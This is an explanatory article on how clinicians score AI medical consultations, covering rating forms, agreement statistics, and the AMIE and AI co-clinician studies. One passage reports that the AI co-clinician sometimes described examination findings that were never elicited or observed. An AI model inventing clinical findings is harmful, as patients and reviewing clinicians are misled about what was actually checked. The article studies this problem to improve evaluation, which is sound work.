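# Clinician review rubrics for AI-generated medical consultations

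## What clinicians are asked to judge in an AI consultation

A clinician review rubric is a form on which doctors or other health professionals judge how well a medical consultation went. It specifies which questions the reviewer answers and how each answer is scored. Medical schools have long used such forms to examine students, and researchers have recently begun using them to evaluate language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they can interview a patient, interpret test results and recommend treatment. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) searched for studies from 2016 onwards in which people rated the reliability of a model's medical answers, and the earliest of the 71 they included date from 2023.

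Clinicians do this slow work because written medical exams, which a model can take in minutes and a computer can mark, are not a sufficient test. Nagda, Lee and colleagues point out in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) that written exams do not reliably predict how a trainee performs with a patient, and they see a similar gap between models' results on fixed questions and in live dialogue. A conversation has no answer key, so somebody has to decide what should have happened in it, and a rubric records those decisions.

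### The stages of a consultation

A doctor seeing a patient with back pain first takes a history: when the pain began, what makes it worse, and any past or family illnesses. Part of the history is a search for red flags, the symptoms or facts that may signal serious disease. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) includes a back pain case in which the doctor had to ask about fever, chills and intravenous drug use. Together these can point to an infection of the spine, which, unlike a strained muscle, needs urgent treatment.

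The doctor then reads any existing test results and decides whether the patient needs more tests. The doctor also checks what medicines the patient already takes, which allergies they have, and whether a new painkiller is safe with their current drugs and at what dose. In person or on video, the doctor usually does some physical examination as well. The doctor then forms an assessment, normally a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. Next, the doctor makes a management plan that covers tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up. Finally, the doctor gives safety advice about which changes should bring the patient back and how quickly.

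Early mistakes can lead to later ones. A doctor who never asks about drug use may leave spinal infection off the differential, order no blood test and send the patient home with ibuprofen. A rubric that scores each stage separately could count that as four failures or as one, depending on how its designers wrote the items. Shah and colleagues revised their forms partly to stop this double counting.

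The example also separates omission (leaving out something needed) from commission (stating or advising something wrong). A reviewer can often spot a wrong dose just by reading it, but has to know what should have been included to notice an omission.

### What the reviewer has to go on

Studies differ in what they show reviewers. Reviewers may see the whole conversation (as a transcript or recording), a summary or clinical note written afterwards, or only the final recommendation. This determines which mistakes they can find.

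If the AI never asks the back pain patient about drug use, a reviewer with the transcript can see that the question is missing. The note might accurately describe three weeks of pain, worse on lifting, with no weakness in the legs, and advise exercise and a painkiller. A reviewer with only the note would see a straightforward case and a sensible plan, and could not tell whether the AI never asked about drug use or asked and left out an unremarkable answer.

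Notes written by human doctors have the same weakness. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared the notes from 49 video-recorded visits at US veterans' clinics with transcripts of those visits. The comparison showed that most of the issues patients had raised were missing from the notes, and that nearly half of the notes contained information or observations the researchers could not verify. Yet on a standard five-point form for note quality, the notes averaged above 4 on every item the researchers assessed except thoroughness.

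Invented findings are just as hard to spot from a note, because they look exactly like real ones. Shah and colleagues tested a video consultation system called AI co-clinician and found that it sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had elicited or observed.

The final recommendation alone gives reviewers the least information of the three. A reviewer can judge whether the advice suits the patient as described, but the description came from the AI's own history-taking. If that history was poor, the reviewer may approve advice that fits the description but not the actual patient.

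Even a transcript leaves out some of what happens in a consultation. Shah and colleagues argue that text-based tests can overestimate a system's ability, because the script describes signs that a doctor would have to notice, such as a rash or laboured breathing. If a patient points to the left side of the abdomen and says "here", the transcript doesn't show where they pointed. Recordings capture these details but take longer to review. In the study by Nagda and colleagues, which tested a video version of Google's medical dialogue system AMIE, the AI and the physicians each held 100 video consultations of about nine minutes. Watching every consultation once would take about 30 hours.

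Nagda and colleagues gave their reviewers recordings, transcripts and a questionnaire that the AI or the physician had completed after the visit, listing diagnoses, observations and recommendations. The questionnaire makes reasoning easier to compare, but the AI could use more computation on it than on its live replies. A high mark for the plan may therefore reflect a better plan than the one the patient heard.

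### The parts of a rubric

A rubric is made up of items, each a single question or criterion. For example, one item on Shah and colleagues' form covers how fully the doctor elicited the family history. Each item has a scale, which may be as short as yes or no. Likert scales are ordered ratings, usually with four or five points, that run from something like "very poor" to "excellent".

An anchor is the written description of what earns a given score. Shah and colleagues scored the case-specific part of their form 0, 1 or 2 and described what counted as absent, partly complete or fully adequate performance, with examples of acceptable phrasing. Other scales leave more to the reviewer's judgment. The five-point communication scale in *Are different medical school admission tests associated with the outcomes*, a study of medical students, describes only its two ends, so each examiner decides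 what a 3 means. Reviews of the field, including *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), recommend that researchers define every option.

Items come in two broad types. A general scale applies the same items, such as "took an adequate history", to every consultation, so its scores are comparable across cases. A case-specific checklist covers what the doctor should ask, find or advise in one scenario, such as "asked about intravenous drug use". Someone with clinical knowledge has to write new checklist items for each case, but the reviewer then doesn't have to remember unaided what to look for.

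Some rubrics list types of error for reviewers to look for and count. AI "scribes" listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, reviewers classified each error in these notes as an omission, an addition, a wrong output, or irrelevant or misplaced text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians recorded on a form whether a draft contained accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (statements with no basis in what the patient said or the record shows) or biased language.

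Most forms also leave room for free text. One reviewer for Nagda and colleagues wrote that the patient had moved the left knee instead of the right and that the AI had not noticed. No general item would cover that specific error. But free-text comments are hard to tally, and reviewers write them inconsistently.

Finally, a rubric may ask for an overall verdict, such as safe or unsafe, or a single rating of the whole encounter. The alternative is to add up the item scores, but a high total can hide a dangerous error. On a 20-point checklist, a consultation that earns every point except the one for sending the patient to hospital scores 95%. Shah and colleagues distinguished "non-negotiable" items, such as recommending urgent evaluation when the case calls for it, from flexible ones that allow for differences of style, but they still computed the total by adding up the item scores.

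### The OSCE, where many of the forms come from

Much of this design comes from the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, which Harden and Gleeson introduced to medical education. Candidates move through a series of stations and carry out a set task at each one, often with a patient actor, a person trained to play a patient from a script. Because the actor gives every candidate the same story, examiners can attribute differences in marks to the candidates rather than to an easier patient.

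Examiners mainly score OSCEs with checklists and global ratings, and often use both. The past examination sheets from the University of Glasgow's medical school used in *The 3-D Skills Model* each had twenty items marked done or not done, plus a global rating. According to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, expert-written checklists often don't show whether a candidate did badly because of a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning, while global ratings can be affected by the examiner's subjectivity and bias.

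AI studies keep the actor and the script but replace the examination room with a chat window or a video call. The script specifies the true diagnosis. In the scenarios of Shah and colleagues, it also marks which facts the patient gives only if asked, and links those facts to red flags and next steps. A reviewer can therefore look up what an unasked question would have brought out, which nobody knows with a real patient.

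### How far reviewers agree

Researchers have two or more people score the same cases and measure inter-rater agreement, because a score that depends mostly on who gave it is a poor measure of the consultation.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers gave the same score. Its drawback is that reviewers can agree by chance. Two reviewers who each rate nearly every consultation safe will match most of the time, even if neither has read any of them.

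Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *a* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Then

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The chance term, *e*, is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their own rate of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts but assigned them independently of the other. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two reviewers' rates of "unsafe" verdicts. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that reviewers guess only on the cases that puzzle them and are certain about the rest.

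Now take 100 consultations:

| | Reviewer B: safe | Reviewer B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: safe** | 92 | 4 | 96 |
| **Reviewer A: unsafe** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 93 of the 100, so *a* = 0.93. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.19, which is poor. For AC1, calculated from the same verdicts, π is 0.045, the chance term is 2 × 0.045 × 0.955 = 0.086, and AC1 is (0.93 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086), or about 0.92, which is excellent.

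The cause is the rarity of the unsafe verdict. When both reviewers call about 95% of cases safe, chance would already give them 91.4% agreement, and kappa credits them only with the small remainder. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It matters a great deal for medical AI, because in any tolerable system serious errors are rare. Changing the numbers a little shows how differently the two statistics behave:

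| 100 consultations | Both safe | Both unsafe | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 92 | 1 | 7 | 93% | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| No unsafe verdict in common | 93 | 0 | 7 | 93% | −0.04 | 0.92 |
| Same rates, verdicts at random (expected counts) | 91.2 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 91.4% | 0 | 0.91 |
| About half the cases unsafe | 47 | 46 | 7 | 93% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Statisticians disagree about whether to trust kappa or AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, had pairs of raters diagnose personality disorders. They concluded that AC1 is superior because it stays close to the percentage agreement when a disorder is rare. In one comparison, two raters agreed that nine of ten patients did not have a disorder and disagreed about the tenth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89.

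Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reply that AC1 can be close to 1 even when the two raters' verdicts are unrelated, as in the third row of the table. They show that Gwet's chance term equals the *disagreement* expected from two independent raters with the same rate of positive verdicts. This term shrinks as the finding gets rarer, so AC1 rises as chance agreement becomes more likely.

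Vach and Gerke seem to have the stronger argument for safety review. A high AC1 in the example mostly reflects agreement about safe consultations, while the review is meant to find unsafe ones. Kappa is unstable here, since a single consultation moved it from 0.19 to below zero. The raw counts are more informative than either statistic. Of the eight consultations that at least one reviewer called unsafe, both reviewers called only one unsafe. A study of whether reviewers recognise danger needs more dangerous consultations in its sample.

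Verbal labels make the problem worse. Researchers often describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.19 is "slight" agreement and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". On the same scale, the example's AC1 would count as almost perfect. Vach and Gerke reject applying the scale to AC1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) also reject it in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, and suggest reporting two or more measures together.

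Gwet's AC2 is a weighted version of AC1 for ordered scores. It gives partial credit when two scores are close. With evenly spaced weights on a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 count as three-quarters of an agreement, and a 1 and a 5 count as none. Kappa also has weighted versions.

Kendall's tau-b compares only the order of two reviewers' scores, not their size. It is the number of pairs of items the reviewers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs with an adjustment for ties. It runs from −1, for reversed rankings, to 1. If one reviewer gives three doctors 5, 4 and 2 and another gives them 4, 3 and 1, tau-b is 1, although no doctor got the same score from both. If the second reviewer gives 4, 4 and 1, the tie lowers tau-b to 0.82. Tau-b is suited to judging which system is better, but it cannot show whether any system is good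 enough, because a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can rank the systems in the same order.

### Agreement is not validity

Reviewers can agree on a score and still be wrong. Two clinicians who read the tidy back pain note might both rate it 5 out of 5 even though the AI missed the infection. Validity is how far a score measures what it is meant to measure, which here is safe and effective care. Geijer and colleagues note that assessing validity requires a standard outside the scores themselves. Poor agreement limits validity because a score that changes with the reviewer cannot track the quality of care very closely. Good agreement removes that limit but does not show that the score is valid.

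A form has content validity if its items cover what a safe consultation requires and it has no irrelevant ones. The usual evidence is that experts wrote or approved the form, which is reasonable but weak. Experts can overlook the same thing, and a form designed for medical students may have no item for a fault that students rarely show, such as reporting an examination that never took place.

Discrimination is a score's ability to separate performers who differ in skill. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound with 45 physicians, both a checklist and a global scale distinguished levels of expertise. Researchers can test a rubric for AI similarly by checking whether it separates a stronger system from a weaker one. They need independent evidence that one system is stronger, because otherwise the rubric may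 only be separating more fluent systems from less fluent ones.

The hardest evidence to obtain is on whether patients whose consultations score well recover sooner, have fewer complications or avoid a return visit. OSCE-style studies cannot provide it, even with carefully trained reviewers, because their patients are actors who do not have the illnesses they portray.

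## Rating scales borrowed from medical examinations: the AMIE studies

Google's AMIE was a text chatbot before it held video consultations, and its developers needed a way to compare its chats with those of doctors. Earlier evaluations of medical chatbots had asked raters about qualities such as fluency, relevance and human likeness. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, considered these criteria much less thorough than those medical educators use, so they built their rating form largely from instruments designed to assess doctors.

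### Where the items come from

The form has 32 items for specialist physicians and 26 for the patient actors. Half of the specialists' items come from the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES), which the UK's Royal College of Physicians uses to examine doctors. The actors' items include the General Medical Council's entire patient questionnaire, which UK doctors use to collect feedback for revalidation, the periodic check that they are still fit to practise. Tu and colleagues also wrote items for both groups based on the advice in King and Hoppe's 2013 review of patient-centred communication, and added items on diagnosis and management for the specialists.

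| Source | Sample item | Scale | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACES | "To what extent did the doctor elicit the PRESENTING COMPLAINT?" | 1 to 5 | Specialist |
| PACES | "How empathic was the doctor?" | 1 to 5 | Specialist and patient actor |
| Patient questionnaire | "This doctor is honest and trustworthy." | Strongly disagree to strongly agree | Patient actor |
| Communication review | Quality of information gathering | Very poor to excellent | Specialist |
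| Communication review | Greeted the patient appropriately | Yes or no | Patient actor |
| Diagnosis and management | Comprehensiveness of the differential diagnosis | Four points | Specialist |

The other history items repeat the first question with "PAST MEDICAL HISTORY", "FAMILY HISTORY", "MEDICATION HISTORY" or "SYSTEMS REVIEW" in place of the complaint. In a systems review, the doctor asks about each of the body's systems to find symptoms the patient has not mentioned. Only specialists answer these history items, which makes sense because patients rarely know which questions the doctor forgot. Both groups answer four PACES items: whether the doctor addressed the patient's concerns, checked understanding, showed empathy and looked after the patient's welfare.

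The specialists' rating items are general, but the specialists could refer to the actor's script, the correct diagnosis and notes on what a good doctor would do. For a patient coughing up blood, for example, the notes listed a chest X-ray, a CT scan, bronchoscopy and spirometry as appropriate tests.

The history items combine thoroughness, which depends on what the doctor asked, with qualities that are largely matters of style. Only the two ends of the scale have anchors. A 1 means that the doctor "appears unsystematic, unpractised, and unprofessional", and a 5 means eliciting the history in a "thorough, systematic, fluent and professional manner". A language model is nearly always fluent, so a specialist could reasonably give a 4 to a smooth interview that left out an important question, and none of the history items mentions red flags.

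Several of the lowest anchors join two faults with "AND". To match the description of a 1 for patient welfare, a doctor must cause discomfort and jeopardise the patient's safety. A doctor who courteously reassures a patient having a heart attack and tells them to go to bed meets only the second condition. Similarly, the lowest anchor for the differential diagnosis requires the list to be poor and to miss the correct diagnosis.

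The history items also have a single opt-out option, "Cannot rate / Does not apply / Doctor did not perform this". A doctor who never asked about medicines can therefore receive the same mark as one who had no reason to ask. Tu and colleagues excluded a case from the significance test for an item if either the doctor or AMIE received the opt-out, so some omissions may have dropped out of the comparison instead of counting against whoever made them.

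Google's researchers later added a rubric for images and documents in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025). Shah and colleagues used TelePACES, a telehealth version of PACES, for the AI co-clinician.

### The original study

Twenty primary care physicians, ten in Canada and ten in India, took part along with twenty patient actors. Each actor played a scenario twice by text chat, once with a physician and once with AMIE, in random order and without knowing which was which. Chats lasted up to 20 minutes. After each chat, the physician or AMIE filled in a questionnaire with a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses and recommendations for tests, treatment and follow-up. Specialists in the relevant field rated both consultations, also without knowing which was AMIE's.

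*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) first appeared as a preprint. The version in *Nature* added ten scenarios in which the patient had no new worrying illness, and three specialists rated each case instead of one.

| | Preprint, 2024 | *Nature*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 149 | 159 |
| Specialists in the pool | 23 | 33 |
| Specialists rating each case | 1 | 3 |
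| Specialist items on which AMIE did significantly better | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Patient-actor items on which AMIE did significantly better | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

In the *Nature* version, AMIE was neither significantly better nor significantly worse on two of the 32 specialist items, which covered whether the recommendation to escalate care was appropriate and whether the consultation was free of confabulation (invented or false statements). These are arguably the items closest to patient safety. Most of the items concern communication, and a tally of 30 wins out of 32 gives a well-structured explanation as much weight as the decision to send a patient to hospital.

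Tu and colleagues report inter-rater agreement in their supplement. In the main article, they state only that a language model's ratings on four PACES items matched the specialists' ratings about as well as the specialists' ratings matched one another, which could be true even if the specialists agreed poorly. Their results use the median of the three specialists' ratings, which makes the scores more stable but hides disagreement. If two specialists give a consultation 5 and the third gives it 2 because of a missed warning sign, the median is 5.

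Specialists rated AMIE above the physicians on every history item, but another experiment in the same study raises a question about those items. When Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose from the physicians' transcripts, it was about as accurate as it was with its own. The actors had also typed a similar number of words to AMIE and to the physicians. The researchers concluded that AMIE and the physicians gathered information about equally well, and that AMIE interpreted it better.

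If so, the specialists' higher marks for AMIE's history-taking probably reflected its order and polish more than the information it gathered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a language model judged the accuracy of the diagnoses and a history has uses beyond diagnosis. An allergy, for example, may have no bearing on the diagnosis but still rule out the usual drug. Even so, the history rating did poorly on one of the few direct checks of what such ratings measure.

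### Does text chat favour the AI?

The obvious objection to the study is that its text format favored the chatbot. Doctors are used to talking, and when they type to a stranger they lose tone of voice and facial expression, which a text chatbot doesn't rely on.

Tu and colleagues concede much of this. They chose text because most people use language models that way, and they argue that the comparison was fair insofar as both sides had the same restriction. But they say the result does not represent ordinary practice, even remote practice, where doctors mostly use text for things like repeat prescriptions and test results. The physicians had two practice sessions, while the developers had trained AMIE for this kind of chat. AMIE also wrote much longer and better-structured replies. Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have raised its empathy scores, because longer replies look like more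 effort and patients tend to be more satisfied when a doctor spends more time with them.

In the video study by Nagda and colleagues, ten physicians could see and speak to the patient actors, which removed part of the handicap of text chat. The physicians kept their own cameras off so that their appearance would not affect the ratings. Clinical evaluators still rated AMIE at least as highly as the physicians on history-taking, diagnosis and management. But the patient actors preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership building, where AMIE had scored higher in the text study. So the chat format probably explains some of AMIE's earlier lead on the relationship items, and less of its lead on the clinical ones. This comparison is loose, because Nagda and colleagues tested a newer AMIE against different physicians and had no physicians using text chat in their main study.

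### Real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used much of the same form with real patients. Between April and November 2025, adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the visit. The physician or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also drafted a management plan, which the researchers kept for rating and showed to neither patient nor clinician.

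Reports of the study give different patient numbers because they count patients at different stages. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those attended their appointment. The safety results cover the 100 and the ratings cover the 98.

A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it on any of four grounds:

- immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
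- significant distress caused by the chat
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

No supervisor stopped a chat, but in three cases a supervisor added something during the chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (October 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

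The first two of these interventions concern red flags and safety advice, two of the main things a review form should check. A stop rule is a one-item rubric with a high threshold, so it does not record a missed question if the supervisor can ask it instead. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

### How evaluators rated the conversations

Eight internists acted as evaluators. Three of them rated each case separately, never one they had supervised, and Brodeur and colleagues again took the median. Some of the results for the conversation were:

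| Item | Very favourable | Favourable | Neither | Unfavourable or very unfavourable | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting complaint | 97 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Systems review | 96 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Past medical history | 83 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Family history | 43 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 43 |
| Medication history | 81 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Accuracy of explanations | 93 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Empathy | 92 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
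| Gathering information | 84 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These marks are excellent, but they can't be compared with clinicians' marks because nobody rated the clinicians' own conversations with the patients. The evaluators also knew they were judging an AI, because the rating items referred to "the AI".

Most of the scores are also so close to the maximum that they could hardly distinguish a good system from a better one. Halfway through the study, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. If the switch made the history-taking slightly worse, an item on which 97 of 98 cases got the top rating was unlikely to show it.

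Family history is the exception, because the evaluators used the opt-out in 43 cases, judging it acceptable that AMIE had left the subject out. That may well be right for a sore throat, but it means the evaluators decided case by case what counted as a complete history, rather than applying a standard set by the form. The four opt-outs for medicines are harder to excuse, since a doctor should nearly always know what a patient is taking.

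Brodeur and colleagues report no agreement coefficient for the three evaluators. A coefficient would have been hard to interpret for most of these items, because kappa can be low despite high agreement when ratings are this uniform (the kappa paradox).

### AMIE's plans against the clinicians'

The evaluators made a blind comparison of AMIE's and the clinician's diagnoses and management plans. The researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length, then had a language model rewrite every plan in one format, with exactly two steps each for tests, treatment and follow-up.

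| Item | Very favourable: AMIE | Very favourable: clinician | Unfavourable or worse: AMIE | Unfavourable or worse: clinician | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 59 | 66 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of plan | 64 | 74 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cost-effectiveness of plan | 66 | 86 | 4 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Practicality of plan | 73 | 91 | 2 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Safety of plan | 86 | 87 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

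The clinicians did significantly better than AMIE on cost and practicality. But when the evaluators compared the two plans side by side and gave an overall preference, they preferred the clinician's plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated the other 47 pairs equal. The separate items are worth having because they revealed a weakness in AMIE's plans that the overall preferences did not.

This weakness may, however, be partly due to missing information. AMIE had no access to the patient's medical records and could not perform an examination. The clinicians could do both, and they also had AMIE's transcript. Brodeur and colleagues think that AMIE, with less information, sensibly kept more diagnoses open, which led to more testing and a costlier plan. The anchors for practicality also refer to "the context of our health system", which the clinic's own staff know best. A developer can therefore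 learn from a low score that the plan was a poor fit for the clinic, but not whether to improve the model's reasoning or give it the records.

The safety row needs more caution than its *p*-value suggests. Two of AMIE's plans and none of the clinicians' had a median in the unfavourable range, meaning that at least two of the three evaluators rated the plan near the unsafe end of the scale. Two cases in 98 could easily be chance, and they barely affect a test that compares scores across all the patients. But a true rate of 2% unsafe plans would matter a great deal in a busy clinic, and this study is too small to establish whether that is AMIE's rate.

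The blinding was also only partly effective. Brodeur and colleagues report that evaluators guessed which output was AMIE's in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct. Any prejudice for or against AI could still have affected the scores. The uniform format also removed differences in length that could matter to a patient, such as those created by a long list of unlikely diagnoses.

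### The chart review as a reference

Brodeur and colleagues checked AMIE's diagnoses against patients' later medical records, which are firmer evidence than opinions of the chat. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's record, including later test results, scans and specialists' notes, and settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of them then separately scored AMIE's list of diagnoses on the five-point Bond/Graber scale, on which 5 means that the list included the actual diagnosis and 4 that it included something very close. They resolved differences by discussion.

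If scores of 4 and 5 count as correct, AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and first in 55.

This reference is better than a rating because later events can prove a diagnosis wrong. But many urgent complaints clear up by themselves, leaving no later events to check the diagnosis against. In 52 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis, and in 35 the final diagnosis was the one the clinician had made at the visit, without a test or a specialist.

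The reference diagnosis was also not fully independent of AMIE, because the researchers had sent that clinician AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. In 57% of the 44 survey responses from clinicians who had been able to read the material, the clinician said that AMIE's chat had probably or definitely changed what they did at the visit. If a clinician adopted AMIE's suggested diagnosis for a minor illness and no test confirmed it, AMIE would be counted as correct even if it was wrong. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the cases without a confirming test, which could be because AMIE influenced the clinicians or because minor illnesses are easier to diagnose. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, which are better evidence.

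### What changed when the patients were real

The patients rated AMIE lower than the evaluators did on all four PACES items that both groups answered, though most of their ratings were still favourable. Brodeur and colleagues note that doctors and patients generally don't agree much on how a consultation went. The patients' scores may even be inflated, since they filled in the survey after the supervisor had answered their questions and corrected any errors.

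Patients' ratings differed most from those in the simulated studies on trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors reveal nothing private when they give a made-up medical history, so their answers to these two questions were probably never very informative. The switch to real patients improved the form most on these questions.

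Other questions on the patient questionnaire suited the new setting poorly. More than a fifth of patients chose the opt-out answer on each of four items, including those on treatment and involvement in treatment decisions. The researchers had told AMIE to leave treatment to the clinician, so patients had little to rate.

The history items were harder to evaluate with real patients because there was no script to check the answers against. If a patient forgot to mention a blood thinner, the transcript would show a sensible question and a plausible answer, and a 5 for eliciting the medication history would be justified. The hospital's record might have revealed the omission, but the item covers how well AMIE asked, and no other item covers whether the resulting list was right. Real patients also depart from the reason for their visit in ways that scripts seldom include. The researchers had to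 exclude two people mid-chat because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem, rather than the complaints they had booked for.

The study also could not show how AMIE handles an emergency. Clinic staff had already diverted patients who needed emergency care, and AMIE sent none of the remaining patients to an emergency department. The original study had at least included an item on escalation, and its scripts specified when escalation was right.

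Finally, the chart review established what was wrong with the patients, but showing whether talking to AMIE helped them would require a comparison group of patients who did not use it. Google is now collaborating on a randomised study across the United States, which Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* presents as a successor to the Boston study.

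## General scales against case-specific checklists: the AI co-clinician study

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored 120 video consultations with both a general scale and case-specific checklists. Their study offers the most direct evidence on whether a different kind of form would have changed the ratings of AMIE's consultations.

Ten internal medicine residents (doctors still in specialist training) played the patients in 20 scenarios. For each scenario they played, residents consulted four "doctors" in random order: the AI co-clinician, a version of it without its planning module, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and one of three board-certified physicians. Ten scenarios had one resident each and the other ten had two, which makes 30 consultations per "doctor". Residents filled in both forms straight after each call.

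### The two forms

Shah and colleagues adapted the general form, TelePACES, from PACES. It has sixteen items, each scored from 1 to 5. Five cover the history and five cover how well the doctor explained things. The rest cover the differential diagnosis, the management plan, the patient's concerns and understanding, empathy, and welfare. As in PACES, only the two ends of each scale have anchors.

Shah and colleagues describe TelePACES as covering safety behaviours such as red-flag screening and escalation, but none of its sixteen items mentions either, and none covers the physical examination. A resident who noticed that the doctor had missed a red flag could only take marks off a related item, such as the systems review or the patient's welfare.

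The checklists cover the same seven domains in every scenario, with an anchor for each of the three scores:

| Domain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Never asks about the symptom | Asks, but without detail | Explores timing, severity, triggers and related symptoms |
| Physical examination | Does not examine, or tries something impossible by video | Misses important visible findings | Adapts the examination to video and records the findings clearly |
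| Clinical reasoning | Misses the diagnosis or chooses a dangerous one | Right diagnosis without reasons, or an irrelevant differential | Right diagnosis with reasons and a sensible differential |
| Communication | No explanation, or alarming language | Partial or full of jargon | Clear, plain and empathetic |
| Treatment | No plan, or an unsafe one | Generic or incomplete | Evidence-based steps that fit the case |
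| Triage | Ignores urgency or wrongly reassures | Suggests evaluation without saying where or how soon | Right destination, with reasons |
| Red flags | Misses them | Asks about some | Rules out all the critical ones |

These anchors require less subjective judgment from the reviewer than "unsystematic" and "fluent" do, but some still give errors of omission and commission the same score. For example, a doctor who offers no treatment and one who recommends something harmful both score 0.

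### How the checklists were built

Shah and colleagues first fixed the domains so that they could combine scores from very different cases. They then wrote the items, which had to be observable and consequential. An observable item describes something a reviewer can see or hear, such as guiding the patient through a shoulder test. A consequential item matters to the diagnosis or the patient's safety, so questions that merely sound thorough earn no credit.

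The researchers then separated the non-negotiable items from the flexible ones. Finally, they piloted and revised the forms and trained the raters to apply the anchors in the same way.

The published example is a 32-year-old construction worker whose two weeks of "upper back pain" actually come from a tear in the supraspinatus, a rotator cuff muscle in the shoulder. The script tells the actor to be vague at first about where the pain is, and to admit only when pressed that lifting his arm makes it worse. He also denies any weakness, which appears only when the doctor asks him to do the "empty can" test, in which he holds his arm out and tries to lift it against resistance. In the sample dialogue, the doctor has him use a water bottle as the resistance.

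The checklist has fourteen items worth two points each:

| Domain | Items | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History | How the injury happened and which movements hurt; whether the pain is from the spine or shoulder; numbness, weakness and instability | 6 |
| Physical examination | Empty can test; tenderness of the back; tenderness of the shoulder; active movement; passive movement | 10 |
| Clinical reasoning | Recognises the tear; avoids needless imaging or a diagnosis of simple muscle strain | 4 |
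| Communication | Explains the injury and recovery time | 2 |
| Treatment | Physiotherapy, painkillers and ice | 2 |
| Triage | Treatment at home | 2 |
| Red flags | Chest pain and any history of heart or vascular disease, to rule out a heart attack or a torn aorta | 2 |

A doctor who accepts "upper back" at face value and diagnoses a muscle strain could lose 16 of the 28 points for that one mistake: the item on spine or shoulder, four examination items, both reasoning items and the explanation. A doctor who forgets to ask about chest pain loses 2. So some double counting survived the revisions, and the total depends heavily on how many items cover each part of the case. The doctor with the wrong diagnosis also gets full marks for triage, since a muscle strain can be treated at home too.

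### The scores side by side

Shah and colleagues converted scores on both forms to percentages. On TelePACES, 0% corresponds to a rating of 1 and 100% to a rating of 5, so 75% is an average rating of 4.

| Form | Item or domain | AI co-clinician | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TelePACES | Management plan | 81.67 | 90.00 | 8.3 |
| TelePACES | Differential diagnosis | 73.33 | 84.17 | 10.8 |
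| TelePACES | Accuracy of explanations | 82.50 | 95.00 | 12.5 |
| TelePACES | Empathy | 72.50 | 92.50 | 20.0 |
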